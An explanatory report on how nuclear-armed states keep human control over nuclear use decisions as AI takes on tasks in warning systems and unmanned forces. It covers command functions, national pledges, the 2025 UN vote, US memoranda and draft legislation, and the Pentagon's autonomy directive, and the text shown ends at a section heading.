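# Human control of nuclear decisions when AI manages unmanned forces

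## Deciding to use nuclear weapons and managing unmanned forces

Nuclear command and control is the set of arrangements by which a national leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons and armed forces carry out that decision. Britain, China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, seven of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, have endorsed, in differing words, the principle that humans keep control of this process, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Militaries are also giving artificial intelligence (AI) more of the work of controlling the movement and targeting of unmanned systems, which are aircraft, vessels and vehicles with no crew aboard, steered by a remote operator or their own software. Most of that work has nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but some of it happens close to an opponent's nuclear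 forces, where it is hard to say which decisions the principle of human control covers.

Decision authority is the legal and actual power to order the use of a weapon, here mainly a nuclear one. Tactical management is moving, tasking, coordinating and targeting forces within an order already given. A president exercises decision authority by ordering a nuclear strike, while a program that calculates a cruise missile's flight path for that strike does tactical management. The definition of decision authority includes both legal and actual power because a person can have one without the other. For example, a bomber crew may be physically able to drop a bomb without the right to do so, and a president with the right to give an order may have no working radio.

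Official texts seldom use either term. They use "human control", "authorization", "employment" (the military word for use) and a human "in the loop", but the division is still visible. US doctrine defines nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of "authority and direction" over nuclear weapon operations. It has a separate name, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), for the people, procedures and equipment that make this possible.

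### The five functions of nuclear command

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, divides nuclear command and control into five functions: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The same five names appeared before the present interest in AI, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) gives the doctrinal meaning of each.

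Force management is the assignment, training, deployment and maintenance of nuclear forces. It is different from tactical management. The national promises do not single out this work, and it would matter little if they did. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the drawbacks and benefits of AI in this field, gives predictive maintenance as a plausible use, in which software estimates when a missile part will fail and crews replace it shortly before. It is not publicly known which countries, if any, do this.

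Planning means writing and revising the plans for nuclear use, and much of it is arithmetic. Engineers model how a target would respond to a nuclear explosion, and planners combine the result with what they know of their own weapons:

probability of arrival = weapon reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

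Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike long enough for its crew to fire it. Multiplying invented values of 0.9 for reliability, 0.95 for survivability, 0.95 for penetration and 0.9 for damage gives a damage expectancy of about 73 percent. Before any of this starts, the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the aims in their guidance. It is unsettled whether the promises of human control also require a person's judgment in the later steps, such as recommending targets.

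Automation is most advanced in situation monitoring, which means gathering and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Missile warning is the most urgent part of this work, and the Pentagon divides it into four steps. First, satellites and radars detect an event. Second, staff and computers combine the data with intelligence. Third, automated displays show the event while officers confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. Fourth, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. Officers look for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current practice as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what machines detect and track.

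AI is now part of the machine half. In September 2025 the US Space Force accepted FORGE, new software that processes data from missile-warning satellites. Oxford (2025), in *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, quotes an executive of the developer on the "AI/ML throughout the stack" (ML is machine learning, the method behind most current AI). That same month, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The two statements are hard to reconcile if missile warning is part of NC3, as it is in Cortino and Murphy (2026), *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. But a contractor's "AI/ML" can mean anything from a modest statistical filter to a large neural network, so Shanahan may have meant something more ambitious.

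In 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software that turns sensor data into alerts about space and missile threats within five seconds. The alerts should include confidence scores and serve human analysts or "automated workflows", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026).

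Decision-making is the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider nuclear use. All the national promises apply to this process. Nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the choice. Software can support the person who decides by sorting information, assessing a situation or proposing options.

Finally, force direction means carrying out decisions to launch, halt, destroy or disable weapons. The United States promises human action in carrying out these decisions as well as in making them, and people are involved at each step between the president and the launcher. After launch, however, a ballistic missile guides itself, and nobody can call it back.

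Cortino and Murphy warn that the five functions look distinct on paper but would blur together in a crisis. This matters most for monitoring and deciding, because a leader with minutes to choose sees very little except what the monitoring system shows.

### How the United States orders a nuclear strike

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, attributes this authority to the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Vice Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs US nuclear operations), whether the president should remain the sole authority for starting and ending nuclear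 use. Correll answered "Yes" in his written responses, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*.

If warning systems detected an apparent attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who would describe the attack and the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a satchel with communications equipment and, reportedly, a book of prepared war plans. The president could pick one of those plans or, if time allowed, ask STRATCOM for another. To give the order, the president would read out personal codes from a card called the "biscuit". The codes confirm the president's identity but don't test whether the order is wise.

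From there the order travels to the forces as an emergency action message, a short coded instruction. STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska can send it to missile silos, bombers and submarines, and aircraft can relay it if the ground stations are gone. Launch crews check the message against codes they hold before they act, and no crew member can launch alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that in every country's known arrangements the order goes down a chain of people, whereas popular accounts have the president pressing a button. The people in the chain are there both to make a valid launch happen and to stop an invalid one.

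General Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, has written that officers must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

A long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a president who wanted to launch before the attack landed would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. The president could also wait, because American submarines at sea would probably survive. Critics in and outside Congress want to limit the president's sole authority, and their dispute is over which humans should decide and how many. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* cites a poll in which 61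 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

### Predelegation and coded locks

The split between holding a weapon and having authority over it is older than AI, and the United States deliberately weakened it in the 1950s. A surprise attack might have killed the president or cut communications with Washington before any order went out, so President Dwight Eisenhower gave subordinates advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called predelegation. He approved it for air defence in 1956 and more broadly in 1957. By the end of 1959, senior commanders had written instructions allowing them to act on their own if an attack was under way and there was no time to reach the president. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of the arrangement, which stayed secret for decades.

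Air defence was the closest precedent. SAGE, one of the first computer networks, directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles towards incoming bombers. One of the missiles, the Bomarc, was in effect a pilotless aircraft, and its later version carried a nuclear warhead. So by the early 1960s the United States had a computer that could steer an unmanned nuclear weapon to its target. The president had authorised this mission in advance, but officers still had to launch the missile.

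Battlefield nuclear weapons made the control problem worse. The Davy Crockett, which reached US troops in 1961, was a recoilless gun that a handful of soldiers could set up to fire a small nuclear warhead a few kilometres. Its short range meant it had to be kept near the front, where the enemy might overrun it and communications were likely to fail first. Its crew needed permission to fire, but nothing in the weapon physically stopped them from firing without it. Members of Congress who toured bases in Europe in late 1960 found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a US sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off.

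In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, officially called permissive action links, for the US nuclear weapons in NATO's hands in Europe. A locked weapon will not arm until someone enters a code held by higher command. Soldiers could now guard, move and aim a weapon that they had no ready means of detonating. The locks built the division between decision authority and tactical management into hardware, so it did not depend on anyone at the front behaving well. However, the locks spread unevenly. US missile submarines went without them for decades and relied on procedure and on the number of crew members who had to cooperate.

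Locked weapons can be used only if the unlock code reaches the forces that hold them. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, the Air Force and Navy at first built systems that could reach only their own forces, and a centralised national system took shape during the 1960s. It included a rocket whose payload would broadcast launch orders if other links failed. US officials describe the goal as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise. Predelegation supported the first requirement but somewhat weakened the second, and locks did the opposite.

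The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command in the 1980s with a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, cites it to show that such automation is not new. By most accounts, leaders had to switch Perimeter on in a crisis. If the system then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass predelegated launch authority to a few officers in a bunker, who would take the final step.

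### In, on and out of the loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" come from conventional weapons. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop when the system cannot engage a target until an operator has selected that target and authorised the attack. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene. An autonomous weapon system, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, may operate with a human on the loop or out of it. The Pentagon has a separate directive for such weapons.

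These labels apply better to individual tasks than to whole machines. A drone may navigate without supervision, flag possible targets while an operator watches, and fire only when that operator presses a key. The label "human in the loop" would accurately describe only the firing.

The phrase "human in the loop" becomes even less precise when governments apply it to nuclear weapons, because the "operator" is a head of government at the end of a long decision-making chain. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes an extreme case in which software does everything from reading satellite data to recommending a launch, and a leader says yes or no. A human is literally in the loop, but the leader has only the information the software supplied on which to base the decision.

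### Three matters close to nuclear weapons

A nuclear-adjacent operation is a non-nuclear operation that affects, or appears to affect, nuclear weapons or their delivery systems, warning systems or command links. Discussions of the subject tend to conflate it with two other matters, though the three raise different questions.

Nuclear-adjacent operations, in the strict sense, are conventional unmanned operations near nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI that is permitted to use non-nuclear means to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the enemy's nuclear forces depend on the same satellites, the enemy may see the attack as a nuclear threat. A promise of human control over nuclear decisions does not cover this case, because the AI is not involved in the attacker's own nuclear command.

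Unmanned vehicles that carry nuclear weapons raise a question of custody. The usual example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. A crewed bomber carries people who can turn back, but on an unmanned vehicle software has physical charge of the weapon between the decision to send it out and the decision to use it, which may be far apart in time.

AI may inform nuclear decisions without controlling any vehicle or weapon. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, worries about tools well outside the nuclear system, such as the image-recognition software of the Pentagon's Project Maven or a language model that helps draft an intelligence assessment. Their output can eventually reach a nuclear decision-maker who does not know that AI helped produce it.

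Pentagon money and attention are going mostly to conventional uses of AI. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was a lower priority than AI in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. If they are right, AI is for now more likely to affect nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear command system than from within it.

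### An undersea case, step by step

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis and one sends out an unmanned undersea vehicle armed with a torpedo. The vehicle comes across a submarine that may carry nuclear missiles.

| Step | Who or what acts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Orders: where to patrol, what to look for, when it may fire | Naval commander | Authority over a conventional weapon |
| Detection of a contact | Software | Management |
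| Classification of the contact | Software, perhaps with an analyst | Management, but ambiguous |
| Following the submarine | Software | Management, but ambiguous |
| Attack | A person, or software under the earlier orders | Authority over a conventional weapon, but ambiguous |
| Response by the submarine's government | National leader | Authority over nuclear weapons |

Orders matter more for an underwater vehicle than for an aerial drone because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. The vehicle must come near the surface, or within range of an acoustic link, to report. A person who is officially on the loop may have no contact with it for hours.

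Detecting a sound and classifying its source both count as management under the definitions, since nobody has ordered the use of a weapon. But the classification determines which of the commander's orders applies. If the commander has allowed attacks on hostile hunter submarines and forbidden them on missile submarines, the classifier's output decides whether an attack is allowed. It may also affect whether anyone thinks to alert a political leader. Some submarines can carry either conventional or nuclear cruise missiles, and nobody can tell from the sound of a hull which are aboard.

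Following a missile submarine involves no shot either. But these submarines are the core of a second-strike force, the weapons a state expects to survive an attack and have available for retaliation, and they survive by hiding. If the other side's staff use a formula like the planners' and cut prelaunch survivability from 0.95 to 0.5 because something is trailing the submarine, the damage they can expect to inflict in retaliation falls from about 73 percent to about 38 percent. Shanahan argues that AI able to find such submarines reliably would raise the temptation to strike first. Whether anyone can track them that well is disputed, but a crew that only suspects it is being followed may still conclude that its submarine is at risk.

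The attack needs only ordinary decision authority. A US president's sole authority covers the use of American nuclear weapons, and sinking another country's with a conventional torpedo is not nuclear use. A naval commander might have the authority to order it. If the orders let the vehicle fire when certain conditions are met, the arrangement has the same structure as Eisenhower's predelegation, with software in the subordinate's place. The effect would still be one associated with nuclear war. The Pentagon's handbook lists missile submarine bases among the typical targets of counterforce strikes, which are meant to destroy an enemy's military capabilities, and here a single torpedo would sink one of the submarines.

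The leader of the government that has lost a submarine clearly has authority over what happens next, but must judge whether the sinking was an accident, a local commander's act or the start of an attempt to disarm the country. The attacking side's leader might want to explain that the unmanned vehicle had misclassified its contact, but would first have to learn this, and the vehicle may not be due to report until the next day.

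## What governments have promised about nuclear decisions

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons relies on people and machines to gather information beforehand and on others to carry out any order afterwards. Nearly every government promise of human control covers the decision itself. Some also cover its execution, and a few cover the information behind it. AI is entering nuclear command mostly in information gathering, where a promise that covers only the decision changes very little.

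The table is based on a literal reading of the main statements, most of which the Arms Control Association has collected. "Unclear" means a government could defend either answer.

| Statement | Key words | Decision | Execution | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Yes | Unclear | No |
| US-UK-French working paper, August 2022 | "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
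| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "informing and executing decisions by the President" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions" | Assumed | Yes | No |
| Pakistan's submission to the UN | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Yes | No | No |
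| China's white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| India's statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Yes | Unclear | No |
| US treaty report, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russian treaty report, May 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

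### The American promise

The American promise began with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory panel led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the panel recommended that key states declare that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who worked for the panel and then at the White House, recalled on ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials thought it odd when he proposed such a statement in mid-2021. He said it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, almost because the officials had larger matters to deal with.

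The published sentence covers more than the panel's. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. This includes the warning and intelligence that inform those decisions and the chain of people between the president and the launcher who execute them. Because the promise also covers ending nuclear use, software that halted a nuclear exchange by itself would break it, just as software that started one would.

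None of this keeps AI out of nuclear command. McGuire says that people who summarise the policy as "no AI in NC3" have it badly wrong. He expects AI to be a great help in early warning, and thinks the point of the policy is that the president presses the button. The sentence also requires a person in the warning process, but how much that person must do depends on what "critical" means. Suppose software detects a launch in satellite data and passes an alert up the chain. If detection is a critical action, an officer must act before the alert moves on. If only the later judgment that an attack is under way is critical, the software can do everything up to that point alone. Current American practice, in which officers confirm events by voice and the NORAD commander weighs the evidence, fits either reading, so the ambiguity has probably not mattered yet.

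In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the promise in its report to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. The administration said it would keep a human "in the loop", "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions, but the report omitted the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". Without that phrase, officials can no longer exempt a task by calling it uncritical, but they also no longer promise a person at each critical task, and a single analyst somewhere in a mostly automated warning process might be enough. The new wording may just be a shorter statement of the same policy. Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that a Pentagon spokesperson had recently denied any change in the policy.

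### The other nuclear-armed states

Britain was the first of the five NPT nuclear states to publish an official policy of this kind, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, although Vaddi describes the American sentence as the first, with Britain and France following later that year. The British strategy promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", however Britain uses AI in its strategic systems. This promise is about who is in charge of the weapons, and it allows a great deal of software around them.

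The United States, Britain and France made a more detailed commitment in a joint paper submitted to the NPT conference that August. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". That phrase is slightly wider than its American counterpart, since a decision to hold back or to change targets also concerns employment. France has relied on the joint wording ever since, and cited it again in its 2026 report.

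The same language reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, which the three allies and Pakistan endorsed. Pakistan therefore backed the wide wording there, but its own submission to the UN uses a narrower one. The submission merely supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", as a principle that some other states have adopted. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". A generous reading would include decisions to move or disperse the weapons, but one short sentence is weak evidence that India meant this.

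In 2023 the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines that any country can join. According to Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the original draft contained the three allies' broadly worded nuclear clause, but the current version does not. A country that joins the declaration today makes no specific promise about nuclear weapons.

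Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference has the widest scope of all and the least detail. In an unofficial translation, Russia says it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. Perimeter, the Soviet system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker, might meet the commitment to human involvement, because a person took the final step. It fits poorly with the commitment to oversight, because its designers built it for use when the highest leaders were dead or out of contact.

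In a December 2024 comment to the UN, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. The objection has merit, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds little clarity about national positions or about what "human control" and "human-in-the-loop" mean. But Russia's own term, "decisive role", is no better defined.

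In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China wrote that final responsibility must rest with humans. To prevent unauthorised actions, it wants people to control "all relevant weapons systems". It did not explain which systems are relevant, so this may not be a promise about nuclear weapons. The sentence could be read to cover armed conventional drones, which no American nuclear promise covers. On that reading, it may still leave out missile-warning networks, which are not weapons systems. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea, the two remaining nuclear-armed states.

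### How the United States and China agreed on one sentence

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The leaders had agreed to work on AI risk at their previous summit in Woodside, California, a year earlier, but made no statement then about control of nuclear weapons.

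The agreement between Washington and Beijing took more than a year to negotiate, Sullivan (2026) recounts in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He gives two reasons. Chinese officials were sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would visibly distance Beijing from Moscow. An official meeting on AI risk in Geneva earlier in 2024 had produced no significant results.

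A reporter in Lima asked what had changed, since China had just refused to endorse the Seoul document. Sullivan declined to speak for China. China may have accepted the Lima sentence because it was a smaller commitment. The sentence omits the words "informing" and "executing", and Vaddi calls it much simpler and less expansive than the American policy. However, the Seoul document also covered many other aspects of military AI, and China may have objected to one of those.

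The participants also differ about what they achieved. Sullivan called it an agreement and Vaddi would not, though Vaddi counts it as a success when the same sentence appears in both governments' readouts, the summaries each publishes after a meeting. Neither claims it averted an immediate danger. Sullivan told the reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and that the two countries needed some basic principle to build on. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would build on it.

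### The General Assembly vote

A year later, the UN General Assembly asked for considerably more in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It called for "human control and oversight" of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. This covers warning sensors and message links at all times, not only when a leader is considering nuclear use. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into practice, and to confirm that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It invited them to inform other states about these measures voluntarily, and put the subject on the agenda for its next session.

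The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to the United Nations record, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Britain and France thus voted against a text that takes note of their own promise, and the United States voted against the same text, which also takes note of the Biden-Xi statement. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives the reasons that states offered. The three Western allies objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear states had discussed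 it among themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems, and complained that it overlooked differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

The votes are weak evidence that any government has abandoned a promise. RSIS suggests that the governments wanted to avoid creating expectations, even non-binding ones, about how they run their nuclear forces. The United States also objected more broadly, opposing a separate resolution on military AI at the same session as a step towards "a global governance regime" for the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The nuclear states seem willing to state the principle in their own words, but not to let other countries specify what it requires.

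### What binds American officials

For about nineteen months, the American promise was also an order to government agencies. In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security, and the White House issued its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) with it. The framework's list of prohibited AI uses included removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The prohibition therefore extended to the information behind the decision.

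The prohibition was fairly strong on paper. Agencies' chief AI officers could waive the framework's minimum risk-management practices for up to a year at a time, but not its prohibitions, according to the full text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a page in an archive of AI policy documents. However, the prohibition covered only the use of AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the listed things. An agency that gradually automated its warning work until its analysts had nothing left to judge could have said that it never intended to remove them. An outsider could not have challenged this in court, because the framework created no enforceable rights.

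Another item on the list barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. It did not mention nuclear decisions, but it addressed part of Shanahan's worry that unlabelled AI-written assessments could reach a nuclear decision-maker. It did not cover analysis that a person had lightly edited. The framework left autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that neither the framework nor the memorandum put significant new restrictions on AI-controlled drones.

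On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump replaced all of this with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but officials had written it to fulfil section 4.2 of Memorandum 25, and it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" could mean. The new memorandum therefore ended the nuclear prohibition and the rule on labelling AI-written intelligence.

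Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to operate within the law and government policy. It also orders a rewrite of the autonomy directive, a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, all within 90 days, a period that ended on 3 September. The new policy or the annex could restore the nuclear bar, and if the annex does so, the public may never know. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, titled its account *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). For nuclear weapons, the title is accurate in that the administration removed an internal rule, but the administration did not change its declared policy, which it had repeated to NPT members only weeks before.

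One statute remains in force, and a president cannot rescind it by memorandum. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. "Should" is weak wording for a law, and the clause is about carrying out the president's decisions. It would not stop an agency from letting software assess an attack and recommend a response.

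Where the clause does apply, it may require more than the other promises do. Vaddi reads "positive human actions" to mean more than the president's order. If a president delegated some choices about, for example, short-range nuclear weapons to a field commander, that commander would also have to act personally. The United States has few such weapons now, but several official commissions have called for more. Vaddi also raises a more distant possibility, in which a president approves a strike option and autonomous systems already in the region hit the targets without further approval. A promise about the president's decision would permit that, but on his reading Section 1638 probably would not, at least if the systems carried nuclear weapons.

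Since June 2026, American safeguards have been uneven across the three stages. The president's constitutional authority protects the decision stage, and Congress has legislated on the execution stage. At the information stage, the only public safeguard specific to nuclear use is the declared policy, which any president can change.

### A proposed ban in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the US defence act for fiscal 2027, approved in June 2026, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Members of both parties, including the Democratic senator Ed Markey and the Republican representative Ken Buck, sponsored the idea in 2023.

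Unlike section 1638, this would be a categorical prohibition. The word "detonation" also extends it to a weapon that has already left its base. But the clause covers only the decision, so software could still select the targets and draw up the strike options as long as a person chose among them. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting a few days earlier, but the committee did not adopt it.

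The bill has moved slowly, for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A motion to begin debate in the Senate had failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the size of the budget. Once the Senate passes a bill, the two chambers must still agree on a common text. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a Republican summary of the defence budget, still cited the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that it had not become law. The nuclear clause is probably still a proposal in early December 2026.

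### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi have also addressed human control, in broader terms than Biden and Xi did. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. He used the administration's preferred name for AI, "SI", short for "super intelligence".

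The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are three different rules. The first would apply to a single drone choosing a single target. The last would apply only to the launch of a major operation, so a general who approved a campaign in the morning would satisfy it for the rest of the day.

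The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's recommendation, whereas Bessent described a joint commitment. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI* reported that Xi had used almost the same wording at the White House in September, so his statement is weak evidence of anything new in Shenzhen.

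No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Both governments' readouts included the Biden-Xi sentence, but the evidence for this agreement is a television interview with Bessent, the US treasury secretary. He was at the meeting, and there is no particular reason to think he invented the agreement.

If Bessent's description is right, the two leaders' commitment covers much more than nuclear use. Biden and Xi's applied only to nuclear weapons, while "major military actions" would also include a large conventional missile strike or an attack by a thousand drones. Nuclear use would clearly still be covered, but the requirement for it would be looser than before, because a person who watches a screen is "involved" in an operation without controlling it.

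A "major" action is also much harder to recognise than a "nuclear" one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments have yet to settle which operations count and how much human participation is enough. Under the Biden-Xi sentence, the unmanned undersea vehicle that comes across a submarine may sink it without anyone's approval, because a conventional torpedo is not a nuclear weapon. Under Bessent's second version, it depends on the type of submarine. Sinking one that carries nuclear missiles would surely be a major action, while destroying a small unmanned craft might not be. The vehicle's own software classifies the submarine, so it would in effect determine whether the rule applied. Under Bessent's third version, the vehicle could probably fire in either case, since a human commander had launched the patrol days before.

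## The rules for AI and autonomous conventional weapons

If the unmanned vehicle that comes across a missile submarine were American, the main published rule for its torpedo would be the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It does not mention nuclear weapons, but a general rule can still require more care when a mistake would do more harm. The omission therefore does not settle whether sending an armed machine near an opponent's nuclear forces requires extra approval.

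### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla is a specific target group, but a type of ship is not. An operator who tells a drone to sink three particular frigates shown on a screen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who tells it to sink any frigate of that class is using an autonomous one. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon can still find and identify possible targets, rank them and time the shot.

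Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The directive does not define "appropriate", which lets the standard vary with the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act, while a drone that hunts for vehicles may have hours. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. The required judgment is about the use of force in general, so a commander who decides where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target has arguably exercised it before the weapon leaves its base.

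A weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input. Operators need a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Engineers must test it against an enemy's attempts to fool it and match its safety features to the "potential consequences of an unintended engagement".

That last clause is the most promising one for operations near nuclear forces, since few unintended engagements could have worse consequences than sinking a missile submarine by mistake. Officials could cite it to demand better classifiers or stricter limits on patrol areas, though nothing obliges them to consider nuclear escalation. They need only reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The clause also covers only mistakes. If a commander orders a vehicle to follow a missile submarine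 and it does so correctly, no unintended engagement has occurred, but the submarine's government may be just as alarmed.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

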